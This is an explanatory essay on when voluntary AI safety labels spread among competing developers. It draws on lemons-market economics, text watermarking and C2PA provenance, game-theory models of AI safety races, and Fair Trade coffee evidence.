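# When voluntary safety labels spread among competing AI developers

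## What a voluntary safety label is and who acts on it

A voluntary safety label is a mark, certificate or public commitment about safety that a firm adopts although no law requires it. Makers of electrical goods have used such labels for more than a century. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) began using them recently, in forms ranging from an auditor's certificate to a hidden signal in a chatbot's text. In older industries, some labels spread to nearly every product, some stayed uncommon, and others lost members or stopped meaning much. Labels exist because buyers cannot find out some things for themselves.

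### Hidden quality

A shopper can judge a shirt's colour before paying and a restaurant's cooking after one meal, but buyers cannot judge some features even after long use. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the economic research, describes a hospital patient who fares badly and cannot tell whether the medical staff were to blame. Economists call such a feature a credence attribute, or in plainer terms a hidden quality. Much of AI safety is hidden in this way, because the most important failures are rare. A company can use a language model for a year without learning how carefully the developer tested it for dangerous behaviour.

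Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, explained how this kind of ignorance affects a market, with used cars as his example. Sellers know whether their car is sound or a "lemon" (a bad car), but buyers do not, so good and bad cars sell at the same price, which reflects the average quality. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep their cars. The average quality then falls, buyers offer less, and the owners of the next-best cars withdraw too.

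In Akerlof's worked example, no cars sell, even though every sale would benefit both sides. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at exactly its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality. If the price is 1, only owners of cars with a quality of 1 or less will sell. The average quality on offer is then 1/2, and a buyer values such a car at 3/4, so nobody pays 1. The same happens at any price *p* up to 2, because the average quality on offer is *p*/2 and buyers value a car of that quality at only three quarters of *p*.

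AI safety raises the same problem as the soundness of a used car. A developer that spends six months on testing bears the whole cost, but buyers who cannot see the difference pay it the same as they would pay a careless rival. Akerlof argues that because buyers rely on the average quality of a group of sellers, the returns to good quality go mostly to the group and only slightly to the seller who supplied it. The comparison is imperfect because his car owners know what they are selling, whereas an AI developer may not know how its own model will behave in unusual conditions. A labeling scheme for AI therefore has to fund the work of finding out, which costs more than getting a seller to disclose what he already knows.

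A label lets buyers pay different prices for goods of different quality. Someone who can check quality marks the goods that pass, buyers pay more for them, and the owner of a good car again has a reason to sell. Akerlof listed guarantees, brand names and licences among the institutions that serve this purpose. Some of them work poorly when quality is hidden. Dranove and Jin observe that warranties are uncommon for professional services because customers struggle to judge the service even afterwards. Stahl and Strausz (2017), in *Certification and Market Transparency*, describe third-party certification as often the only way to make a market with hidden quality more transparent. However, Creane, Jeitschko and Sim point out that certification lowers the average quality of the goods that remain uncertified, which can push some good producers out of the market.

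### Who can make or break a label

Five parties act on a label. The developer decides whether to adopt it and can later drop it. It can also make a unilateral commitment, a safety step it takes whether or not its rivals do the same. Buyers can pay extra for labelled products, ignore the label, or avoid products that carry it. A gatekeeper is a retailer, insurer, platform or large purchaser that can refuse products without the label, and one such refusal may outweigh the opinions of many buyers. Dranove and Jin note that many American insurers will not pay for treatment at hospitals that lack the hospital industry's own credential, so the credential can matter to a hospital even if its patients have never heard of it.

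The certifier decides who may carry the label and checks that they still deserve it. Some certifiers can work from public records, as the magazine *U.S. News & World Report* can when it ranks colleges. Others, like the hospital rater Leapfrog Group, need data from the organisations they judge. An auditor of an AI developer usually needs the developer's data too, because training records and internal test results are rarely public. Many certifiers also depend on fees from the firms they examine, which can tempt them to be lenient.

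Governments have the most options. They can require a label by law, run one themselves, or reward firms that earn one. Two US agencies run Energy Star, the label for energy-efficient appliances. *Market Development* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, raises the possibility of legislators creating "safe harbors" for certified AI systems, meaning protection from some lawsuits.

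One body can fill two of these roles. In 1894 the National Board of Fire Underwriters, a group of insurers, founded the bureau that later became Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical devices for a fee. Insurers pay for fire damage, so they had their own reason to want the tests to be honest.

### Three kinds of AI label

AI developers use quality certificates, provenance marks and public promises as voluntary safety labels. A quality certificate records that someone examined a product or firm and found that it met a standard. It can result from an outside audit of a model or from an assessment against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. A provenance mark goes on the output and records where a text, picture or sound came from. A public promise concerns the development work, such as a pledge to run certain tests before each release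 or to hold back a model that proves too dangerous.

A firm can advertise a certificate that praises its product, but an "AI-made" mark offers no praise, and many users would rather do without it. The Verge's *OpenAI won't watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught*, summarising a 2024 *Wall Street Journal* report, says that OpenAI had a text watermark ready for about a year while its staff disagreed over releasing it. Some ChatGPT users had said they would use the product less. Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* notes that some services will presumably keep offering unmarked text, so these users could switch to one of them.

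The worry returned in August 2026, when Anthropic announced a watermark for text written by its Claude models. Bergmann (2026), in *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here's what you need to know*, reported a fear that the mark would be a "scarlet letter" on anyone who uses AI, which he thinks is mistaken. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude only to clean up or translate a human draft could leave an AI signature on it. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) confirms this for translation, where Claude picks every word. Light proofreading may change too few words for the watermark to register.

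Nor did Anthropic sell the watermark as an attraction. The law firm note Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text* points out that the news came in a help-page update, and reads this as a sign of legal compliance. (Anthropic was following an EU code that is voluntary in form, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) explains, but helps signatories to meet a binding law.)

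Certificates and provenance marks also inform different people. A used-car buyer wants the information on a certificate. A chatbot user already knows that a machine wrote the text, so the mark informs the user's teacher, client or readers instead. Because the paying user gains little from the mark and may lose by it, they have much less reason to pay more for a labelled product, as Akerlof's remedy requires.

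### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, then draws one at random according to those probabilities. In Anthropic's example, "The weather today was cold and", the next word is likely to be "overcast" or "grey", and the reader loses nothing either way. A statistical watermark uses thousands of such choices to leave a pattern in the text.

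*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes the simplest version. Before the model picks each token, a secret key and the preceding tokens determine a random-looking split of the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and the program makes the green ones slightly more likely. Readers don't notice the change, but someone with the key can rebuild every split and count the green tokens in the text.

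*Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study for the European Commission, gives a numerical example. In a watermarked passage of 100 tokens, 72 were green. If half the vocabulary is green at each step, an unmarked passage of that length should have about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 5. The watermarked passage is 4.4 standard deviations above that, and a count that high would occur by chance in about one in 185,000 unmarked passages. An unmarked passage of 91 tokens had 51 green ones (56%), a surplus that occurs by chance about one time in eight. The detector in the example flags a passage at 4 standard deviations above the expected count.

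Green lists tilt the model's choices slightly, which can affect the writing. SynthID-Text, the method that Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, developed at Google DeepMind, largely avoids this by holding a small tournament for each token. In their three-round illustration the model first draws eight candidates from its ordinary probabilities. The key and the last few tokens (four, in their experiments) give each candidate a score of 0 or 1 for each round. Candidates meet in pairs, the higher scorer goes through, and the last one standing becomes the next token. Averaged over the random scores, every token comes up as often as it would have without the watermark. The detector then computes the mean score of the finished text:

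Score = (1/*mT*) × the sum of all the tokens' scores in all the rounds,

where *T* is the number of tokens and *m* the number of rounds. Marked text tends to score higher than unmarked text. Dathathri and colleagues compared user feedback on nearly 20 million responses from Google's Gemini and found no loss of quality. Claude's watermark is a version of the same method.

A detected watermark is evidence that a particular developer's model processed the text at some point. It does not show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it, who the user was, or whether the text's claims are true. Watermarking also requires text in which the model can choose between words. Only one word can follow "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", and much computer code is equally constrained. Short passages hold too little evidence, and UNU's *Provenance, Not Proof* notes that the EU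 code exempts text under 200 tokens. The absence of a watermark proves almost nothing, since the text may have been written by a person, by another company's model, or by Claude in a passage too short to test.

Checking a text for Claude's watermark requires the key, or a detector run by someone who has it. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* states that the company's text detector is still in private preview, open to groups such as regulators, fact-checkers and independent researchers. Stellman (2026) observes in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people cannot test a text. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to establish from Claude's answers alone whether they carry a watermark, but his planned test was inconclusive. The watermark is thus a hidden quality too for the general public, who take the developer's word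 that it is there.

### How signed metadata works

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, C2PA for short, publishes an open format that leaves the picture or sound as it is and attaches a signed record to the file. Users see the record under the name "Content Credentials". It works like this:

1. The tool that makes the file, whether a camera, an editing program or an image generator, writes down where the file came from and what happened to it. A dedicated field records any use of AI.
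2. The tool computes a hash of the content, a short string of characters that no longer matches if anybody alters the content.
3. It signs the record, hash included, with a private key and usually embeds the result in the file.
4. The viewer's software recomputes the hash, checks the signature with the matching public key, and looks the signer up on a list of trusted signers.

A valid credential shows who signed the record and that nobody has altered the content or the record since. It doesn't show whether the content is true, so a signed photograph of a staged scene would pass every check. In its explainer, C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without credentials, because attaching them is optional.

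Metadata carries far more detail than a watermark but does not always stay with the file, while a watermark is part of the content. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) says the company puts both on its images for this reason. If OpenAI's public checking tool finds neither, the result is inconclusive. People will be able to infer more from a missing mark only when most generators mark their output.

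### Spread, persistence and collapse

A label spreads when it reaches most of a market, which is best measured as a share, ideally of products sold. Membership counts are a poor substitute. NTIA cites about 1,700 manufacturers and 1,200 retailers in Energy Star, and Anthropic puts the signatories of the EU code at around 190, but neither gives the number of firms that stayed out. For provenance marks, the relevant share is coverage, the portion of all AI-made content that carries a mark when it leaves the generator. Anthropic's help page lists 19 Claude models with text watermarks, six of which may not mark text reliably under some settings. That is useful evidence about one developer, but it doesn't show how much of the world's AI text those models produce.

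A label persists when the firms that adopted it keep using it. One year of full membership is weak evidence of this. Renewals over several years are better evidence, especially if the label put its members at a disadvantage in that time because a rival dropped it or customers complained. If a law makes the label compulsory partway through, later membership reflects the law and no longer shows that firms would choose to keep the label.

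A label collapses when it loses members or meaning until it no longer informs buyers. Loss of meaning is harder to detect than departures, because membership can grow while the certifier lowers its standards or stops checking. Testing labelled and unlabelled products side by side can reveal it. If the labelled products do no better, and the unlabelled ones have not caught up, the label has collapsed, however many firms display it. The equivalent test for a provenance mark is whether detectors still find it in content known to come from a participating generator and do not find it in other content.

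The labels that come to mind most easily are the ones that lasted. NTIA's models for AI certification are Energy Star and LEED, a rating for green buildings, both large and well known. Dranove and Jin's short history covers Underwriters Laboratories, Moody's bond ratings and *Consumer Reports*, all still in business. Studying only these could make a clear standard and an expert tester seem sufficient, because it would leave out any failed labels that had both. A fairer comparison would follow every label that an industry launched in some period, including those that closed within a few years. This takes longer because defunct certifiers seldom leave much of a record, but a success rate that omits them will be too high.

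## When labelling pays for one developer

Developers keep a voluntary label only while they find it worthwhile. This depends partly on their rivals, because a label that drives customers to unlabelled competitors may not drive any away once every developer has it. A small formula with invented numbers illustrates this.

### The developer's sum

Let *s* be the share of a developer's rivals that label, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The developer's gain from labelling, compared with staying unlabelled, is

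G(*s*) = *v* + *g* − *c* − *L*(1 − *s*) + *k*·*s*

where

- *v* is what buyers add, through higher prices or extra sales;
- *g* is the value of the access that a gatekeeper grants only to labelled products;
- *c* is the cost of the label, including tests, audits, fees and delay;
- *L* is the custom the developer loses if every rival stays unlabelled, a loss that shrinks as rivals join;
- *k* is the benefit of a standard that everyone shares, such as a single detector that works on every company's output.

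Suppose *v* = 2, *c* = 1, *L* = 5 and *k* = 2, and there is no gatekeeper, so *g* = 0. A developer that labels alone gains 2 from buyers, pays 1 and loses 5 in business, which leaves it 4 worse off. If all its rivals label too, it loses no business and gets the full benefit of the shared standard, so it is 2 − 1 + 2 = 3 better off. Every developer would prefer a market in which all of them label, but each would lose by labelling first.

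Somewhere in between, labelling starts to pay. Collecting the terms gives G(*s*) = (*v* + *g* − *c* − *L*) + (*L* + *k*)*s*, which rises steadily with *s* and reaches zero at the tipping point:

*s** = (*c* + *L* − *v* − *g*) / (*L* + *k*)

With the numbers above, *s** = (1 + 5 − 2 − 0) / (5 + 2) = 4/7, or about 0.57.

With eleven such developers, each has ten rivals. If five agree to label, each member has four labelled rivals and loses 1.2 by staying, so the agreement fails. If seven agree, each member has six labelled rivals and gains 0.2 by staying. Each outsider then has seven labelled rivals and would gain 0.9 by joining, so the remaining four join too. The same firms, with the same costs and buyers, can therefore end up with a universal label or none, depending on how many start together. A universal label can also collapse if enough members leave at once.

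Adding a gatekeeper whose approval is worth 5 gives a developer that labels alone a gain of 2 + 5 − 1 − 5 = 1. The formula then puts the tipping point at −1/7. Because this share is below zero, labelling pays even if no rival joins. The same is true whenever the gatekeeper's approval is worth more than 4.

Each lever in the real world moves a particular term. Here is what happens when one term changes and the others stay at their starting values:

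| Change | Term | Gain if alone | Gain if all label | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | −4 | 3 | 0.57 |
| Buyers pay more for labelled products | *v* from 2 to 4 | −2 | 5 | 0.29 |
| A large customer or insurer insists on the label | *g* from 0 to 5 | 1 | 8 | none needed |
| A subsidy or free tools cover the cost | *c* from 1 to 0 | −3 | 4 | 0.43 |
| Fewer customers leave for unlabelled rivals | *L* from 5 to 2 | −1 | 3 | 0.25 |
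| The shared standard becomes more useful | *k* from 2 to 4 | −4 | 5 | 0.44 |

A better shared standard helps the first adopter only if it makes labelling cheaper, because the *k* term is zero when no rival labels. An open format such as C2PA's can also help a half-adopted label spread further.

The formula is less favourable to "AI-made" marks than to certificates, because the user who pays for a chatbot gains little from a watermark. That puts *v* close to zero, and setting it to zero raises the tipping point from 0.57 to 0.86. The ChatGPT users who disliked the idea of a watermark count towards *L* if they would move to an unmarked rival. Those who would use chatbots less make *v* negative, because a company loses business from them even when every company marks its text. If *v* falls below −1, labelling loses money even when every company does it, and only a gatekeeper or a law can sustain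 it.

With real buyers, *v* may change as a label spreads. In *Market Structure, Reputation, and the Value of Quality Certification*, Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus studied eBay's "top rated seller" badge in the UK. The badge raised demand more in product categories where few other sellers had it, in more competitive markets, and for sellers with short track records.

If a label is valuable because it is scarce, adoption can stall partway. Suppose buyers add 4 for a lone labeller but 5 less than that when all rivals label, and let *c*, *L* and *k* each equal 1. The gain from labelling is then 2 − 3*s*. Labelling pays for the first firm without outside help, but adoption stops once two thirds of its rivals have joined. A new AI company with no reputation might want such a label more than an established one.

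### What buyers make of silence

A label can also become more valuable as it spreads, if buyers become suspicious of firms without it. In the classic theory, this suspicion alone makes nearly every seller disclose (Grossman, *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, 1981; Milgrom, *Good News and Bad News*, 1981).

Akerlof's cars again range evenly in quality from 0 to 2, and buyers pay exactly the quality they expect, but this time every owner can prove the car's quality for free. If no one did, each car would sell for the average, 1, so everyone with a car worth more than 1 gains by proving it. Buyers realise this and value an unproven car at 0.5, the average of those that remain. Owners of cars worth between 0.5 and 1 then gain by proving quality too, which lowers the price of an unproven car to 0.25, and so on until only the owner of the worst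 car has nothing to gain. Economists call this unravelling. Buyers end up knowing the quality of every car, so good sellers don't leave the market until trade stops, unlike in Akerlof's original example.

The argument depends on several assumptions. Sellers must know their own quality, be able to prove it at no cost, and be unable to get away with lying. Buyers must notice when a seller discloses nothing, understand that it could have disclosed, and agree on what counts as better. Dranove and Jin try to explain why unravelling fails in practice, then ask whether governments should make disclosure compulsory when it does. Changing the assumptions one at a time shows how disclosure can remain incomplete.

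If proof costs 0.25, disclosure stops spreading at cars worth 0.5. Cars without proof then sell for 0.25, so disclosing would raise the price of a 0.5 car by 0.25, which only covers the proof. A quarter of sellers stay silent. If proof costs 1, nobody discloses, because even the owner of the best car would gain no more than 1.

Ignorance is a bigger problem in the case of AI. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that if some sellers do not know their own quality, sellers with bad news can hide among them. Suppose half of car owners have never had their car tested, and buyers know this but cannot tell which half. The price of a car sold without a test result then settles at about 0.83, and roughly 41% of the owners who have a result withhold it. Similarly, outsiders cannot distinguish a developer that never tested its model for dangerous abilities from one that tested it and disliked the result, since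 neither publishes anything. A promise made in advance to run a given test and publish whatever it finds prevents developers from hiding bad results this way, but a certificate that firms apply for only after a good result does not.

Safety claims are also hard to prove. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, points out that a safety claim is about what a system will never do, and that no finite set of tests can settle this for a system that accepts almost any input. In a pilot sample of ten research papers on AI alignment (keeping a system's aims compatible with human values), Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. This is weak evidence about labels, because one person coded only ten papers, and research papers are not product labels. Still, if even researchers in the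 field rarely get their safety claims checked, buyers have little reason to treat a missing check as a sign that a product is unsafe.

Unravelling also has to start with someone who has favourable information to disclose, and the fact that something is AI-made is seldom favourable. People who made a text or picture without AI are the ones who would gain by proving where it came from. A photographer may therefore want a signed record from the camera, but that gives the company behind an image generator no reason to mark its own output.

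### Rushing a release

Economists have also modelled competition over AI safety directly. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study when two identical firms release new systems that may be unsafe. Each firm can release its system at once, or test it internally for a period and then release it if the tests find nothing wrong. A firm that releases an unsafe system is liable for the harm and then withdraws the product. A firm that releases a safe system first keeps more than half the market when the other firm enters.

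A worked case with invented numbers shows the trap. Count the profit from a safe product with the whole market for one period as 1, and let the liability for an unsafe one also be 1. Tests are perfect, the two systems are so alike that both are safe or neither is, and a head start secures three quarters of the later market. If the chance that the systems are unsafe is 52%, the formulas of Choi and colleagues give these expected profits:

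| | Rival waits | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Firm waits | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Firm rushes | 0.32 | 0.22 |

Each firm does better by rushing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore rush and earn 0.22 each, although they would earn 0.24 each if both waited for the tests. A promise alone to test first would not stop this race to the bottom, because each firm would gain by breaking it.

At a 58% chance of danger, the sums change:

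| | Rival waits | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Firm waits | 0.21 | 0.105 |
| Firm rushes | 0.155 | 0.13 |

Now a firm does best by copying its rival. Both may wait, or both may rush because of what Choi and colleagues call fear of missing out. This is the same tipping point as before, but with only two firms. Here a public promise to wait could be enough to prevent a rush if the rival believes it, since a firm that expects the other to wait has no reason to rush.

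A bigger head start makes the race to the bottom more likely. So does greater similarity between the systems, because it raises the chance that both turn out safe and the firms compete in the later market, where the head start matters. Choi and colleagues also find the opposite distortion when tests are poor and the systems are alike. Each firm then prefers to let the other release first and learn from the result, so fewer firms release early than would maximise their joint profit.

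They recommend making a firm's liability increase with the harm it could cause, to align private and social incentives. They would also support open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, to weaken first-mover advantages. They think direct regulation may be justified where fear of missing out drives the race. But they leave out how much a firm spends on making its system safer, a choice that matters for safety labels. Firms in their model can find a fault or wait for it to appear, but they cannot spend money to make a fault less likely.

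### Spending on safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines that choice, and its results are more favourable to competition. In the paper, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms. The paper's example is travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking. Such accidents lose an agency money and damage its reputation. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each firm over the fee. The firms can add safety training of their own before they compete for customers.

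The competing firms spend more on safety than would maximise the profit of the industry as a whole, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from the others. In Tsoy's equations, with five firms whose products are moderately close substitutes (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), a cut in one firm's accident costs raises that firm's profit about 2.3 times as much as it raises the industry's total profit. More competitors do not always bring more safety, however, because each extra firm reduces the profits of the rest, and each firm then spends less on safety.

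The provider, by contrast, may spend less on safety than its customers would jointly be willing to pay for. Its safety work helps all of them, but it can recover only part of the value through fees. If it has half the bargaining power and charges by subscription, for example, it collects half of what the work is worth to them.

The firms in Tsoy's paper gain from safety even without a label. Accidents cost them money, so they save by preventing them, whatever buyers can see. This is plausible for a chatbot's everyday mistakes, which are frequent enough for a travel agency to count. Safety labels are needed most for catastrophic risks, which Tsoy excludes and for which a firm may see no return on safety until it is too late.

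### Promises with penalties

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to modelling a label. It uses evolutionary game theory, in which players copy strategies that earn more, so strategies spread or die out. Two developers race for a large prize. A developer that skips safety work moves 1.5 times as fast in the paper's main example, but if it wins, a disaster may wipe out its gains.

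If we ignore the small income along the way and count half the prize, won at normal speed, as 1, two careful developers get 1 each. At a 50% risk of disaster, two careless developers expect 0.75 each. A careless developer racing a careful one expects 1.5, and the careful one gets nothing. Both would do better if both were careful, but carelessness spreads. With these speeds, this conflict arises when the risk is between about 33% and 78%. Below that range, both developers do better by skipping the safety work. Above it, the risk is high enough that carefulness spreads by itself.

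Han and colleagues then let the developers make a pact before the race. The pact takes effect only if both agree. A developer that breaks it loses speed, but one that declines to join faces no penalty. At intermediate risk, the most successful strategy is to offer the pact, work safely if the other side accepts, punish it if it cheats, and skip the safety work if it refuses. This strategy removes most of *L* from the formula, because its users never work slowly and carefully against a rival that has openly refused to do the same. Since the promise is conditional, its success is poor evidence that a unilateral commitment would also succeed.

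The penalty has to slow a cheat substantially. In the main example, it cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, below that of a careful developer. The pact works well when punishing a cheat barely slows the other developer. When it slows both equally, some developers sign and cheat. The results are similar if an outside institution does the punishing, but in both versions somebody has to notice the cheating. Players in the model can see it, but real developers often cannot see one another's safety work, so their pact would need a certifier, which Han and colleagues do not model.

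People seem to behave conditionally too. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 online participants raced in pairs. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices raised the chance that a winner would lose everything, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

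Both predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance failed. Players facing a 90% maximum did not choose Unsafe less often than those facing 60%, and a separate test of players' attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. The rival's last move did predict them. For a player who had just chosen Safe in a level race, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were nearly twice as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. The researchers found this pattern only after their planned tests had failed, and they warn against reading it as cause and effect. It fits the idea that a rival's behaviour can matter more to a developer than its own risk, although volunteers playing for small sums are very different from the board of an AI company.

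Simulated players are not an easy substitute. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), an evolutionary model predicted Unsafe play 99.2% of the time at low risk, 98.0% at medium risk and 1.9% at high risk. Alibaba's language model Qwen, playing against itself, never chose Unsafe at any risk level when the instructions described a technology race. When the instructions described other scenarios with the same payoffs, it chose Unsafe up to about a third of the time.

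### Where the models disagree

Choi and colleagues find that competition can make firms less careful, while Tsoy finds that it can make them spend more on safety. Most of the difference comes from what they assume about speed and harm. Choi and colleagues' model rewards the firm that finishes first, and much of the harm from an unsafe release falls on other people. Tsoy's model has no race, and firms pay for accidents themselves. Both can be right about different products. The travel agency has good reason to improve its chatbot, while the company that trains the underlying model may still have good reason to release it too soon.

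Their advice on liability is harder to combine. Choi and colleagues want liability to grow with the possible harm. Tsoy shows that merely moving existing liability from the firms to the provider changes nothing, because the provider raises its fees to match. In Tsoy's model, new liability makes safety work more worthwhile but also leaves everyone with less profit to pay for it. Which effect is larger depends on how far safety work can reduce accidents.

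Han and colleagues would punish only developers that break a pledge, since nobody can be sure early on whether a new technology is risky enough to justify slowing it down. This approach is attractive when the risk is low, because it leaves harmless experiments alone. In their model, the careless winner bears the loss from a disaster, so a developer that openly refuses the pledge risks its own prize. If a disaster also harms the public, developers that refuse are risking other people's safety too, which makes the approach less convincing and strengthens the case that Choi and colleagues make for regulation.

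None of the three models includes buyers who cannot see quality and must decide whether to trust a label. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that existing work focuses on winner-takes-all races, and it calls for models that include users, institutions and social pressure. *Trust or Check?* (2026) adds users who choose whether to adopt an AI system and how often to check its output, and finds that unsafe development can persist or even dominate when punishment is weak. Checking output helps users catch mistakes they can recognise, but it cannot reveal a hidden quality.

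Han and colleagues also leave out gatekeepers, although their comparison of AI with vaccines comes close to describing them. A company that wins a vaccine race collects its prize only after showing the authorities that the vaccine is safe, whereas the winner of an AI race can usually release its product without doing so. In the formula, vaccine approval corresponds to a *g* so large that no company can do without approval.

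## Whether buyers reward a safety label

Proposals for voluntary labels usually rely on *v*, the extra sales or higher prices that a label brings. In one such proposal for AI, published in ProMarket, an independent body would rate AI products much as the film industry rates films. The article predicts that developers that took part would "likely experience a financial boost" as parents looked for reliable products, but it gives no sales figures to support this. Most people say in surveys that they would pay more for responsibly made goods, which seems to support the prediction, but they do not always shop that way.

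### What shoppers say and what they buy

Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira tested such answers in supermarkets in *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade*. The Fair Trade label promises farmers in poor countries at least a minimum price for their crop. This quality is hidden, because drinking the coffee doesn't reveal what the farmer earned. In a 2006 survey that they cite, more than 75% of American coffee buyers said they would pay at least 50 cents a pound extra for Fair Trade coffee, about 16% above the average price, and more than half said they would pay at least a dollar extra. Yet Fair Trade coffee had only a little over 3% of the US retail market a few years later. That gap alone does not prove that people exaggerated, because some of their shops may not have stocked the coffee.

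In 2008 and 2009 Hainmueller and colleagues ran two experiments in 26 New England stores of a large grocery chain. Both used the stores' two best-selling Fair Trade coffees, a French Roast and a cheaper blend, which customers took from self-service bins.

The first experiment did not change prices. Each store displayed a Fair Trade label on the bins for four weeks and, for another four, a placebo label of the same size and colour that gave only the supplier's brand name. The researchers paired similar stores and chose at random which of the two would start with the real label. The Fair Trade label raised sales of the two coffees by about 8% in a simple comparison and by about 10% in a model that allowed for customers switching between coffees. The two coffees normally brought in about $300 per store each week, so the label added roughly $24 to $30. Some of this replaced sales of other coffees.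 Sales of an unlabelled, darker French Roast fell by about 9%.

In the second experiment, half the stores at a time charged a dollar more per pound for both coffees, under a sign that linked the higher price to Fair Trade. The other stores kept the old prices and a plain Fair Trade sign. The two coffees fared very differently (the last column multiplies the change in price by the change in quantity):

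| Coffee | Usual price per pound | Test price | Change in quantity sold | Change in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French Roast | $11.99 | $12.99 | +2% | +11% |
| Cheaper blend | $10.99 | $11.99 | −30% | −24% |

Earlier promotions suggested that a 1% price rise normally cut sales of these coffees by about 4%. At that rate French Roast should have lost a third of its sales, but it lost none. This estimate of the change in its sales is rough, with a 90% confidence interval from a 13% fall to an 18% rise. The cheaper blend lost nearly as many sales as an unlabelled coffee would have. Only one other coffee had also sold for $10.99, and many of the blend's buyers seem to have switched to it.

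The label was worth a dollar a pound to one group of customers and almost nothing to another group in the same shops. An AI developer might find the same division between customers who choose a model for its quality and those who choose the cheapest one that meets their needs.

Extra sales at an unchanged price were the more dependable gain. Large American coffee sellers typically charge no more for Fair Trade than for comparable coffee, presumably because certification adds so little to the cost of a bag that they can absorb it. An AI developer could also absorb the cost of a cheap measure such as a watermark. Several months of extra testing before a release would cost far more, and a 10% rise in sales might not cover it.

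### How new suppliers used up the premium

Even when customers pay extra, sellers may not keep the gain. de Janvry, McIntosh and Sadoulet (2015), in *Fair Trade and Free Entry*, studied the sales records of an association of about 100 Central American coffee cooperatives from 1997 to 2009. To compare coffee of equal quality, they looked at single deliveries that the association had split, selling part as Fair Trade and part as ordinary coffee in the same month.

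A Fair Trade certificate gives a cooperative the right to sell at the Fair Trade price but does not guarantee a buyer. The cooperative pays to certify all its coffee, and it earns the premium only on the part that Fair Trade buyers take. Its gain per pound of certified coffee is therefore

gain = *f* × *P* − *c*

where *f* is the fraction it sells as Fair Trade, *P* is the premium over the market price, and *c* is the cost of certification per pound.

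Suppose the premium is 10 cents a pound and certification costs 3 cents a pound. A cooperative that sells its whole crop as Fair Trade gains 7 cents a pound, so other cooperatives get certified too. Fair Trade customers still want the same amount of coffee, so each cooperative sells them a smaller fraction, *f*, of its crop. Joining stops paying when *f* falls to 3/10. Raising the premium to 60 cents would help only until more cooperatives joined and *f* fell to 3/60, or 5%.

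The association's records fit this account. All its coffee was certified, but it never sold more than 28% of its ordinary (non-organic) coffee as Fair Trade in a year. When world prices collapsed to around 61 cents a pound in 2001–03, the guaranteed minimum put the Fair Trade price about 60 cents higher, and the share sold as Fair Trade fell as low as 13%. Averaged over all the certified coffee, the premium was about 10 cents a pound. The net gain averaged 2.5 cents a pound over the thirteen years, and from 2005 to 2009 the association lost 1.2 cents a pound.

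Farmers decide on certification each year without knowing what the world price will be. They may accept small losses in good years to get the guaranteed minimum price in bad ones, which is how de Janvry and colleagues explain the losses after 2005. Nobody limited the number of members, and certifiers earned a fee for each certification. Small farmers who could have met the rules could produce about seven times as much coffee as Fair Trade buyers bought.

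The same arithmetic limits how far buyers alone can spread an AI certificate. If 100 business customers would each pay an extra $10,000 a year for a certified model, and certification cost each developer $200,000 a year in tests and audits, the extra $1 million would cover the cost for five developers. If a sixth joined, the average share would fall below the cost. In a market of twenty developers, the label would spread to only a quarter of them, even if all twenty could pass the tests. Spreading it further would require more willing customers, a cheaper certificate, or pressure from someone other than buyers.

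The loss of the premium matters less for safety than for farmers' incomes. Fair Trade exists to make farmers better off, so it fails if they only break even. De Janvry and colleagues contrast it with organic certification, where the higher price pays for a costlier way of farming. A safety label is closer to organic certification, because the testing still happens if the extra revenue only covers its cost. But a developer that only breaks even has little reason to keep the label when demand weakens or costs rise. Some Guatemalan cooperatives gave up their Fair Trade certificates after 2006, when coffee prices had improved, and all of them named the cost as the main reason.

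### What people would pay for safer AI

Much of the recent evidence on AI concerns privacy, which affects the customer directly, and a lot of it comes from hypothetical choices. For *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026), who works at the company Profound, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. Each respondent chose six times between two imaginary subscription plans, or neither. The plans differed in price, whether humans reviewed conversations, whether the company trained its models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. Zou estimates that users would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers out of their conversations, more than they would pay to avoid either model training or sponsored content.

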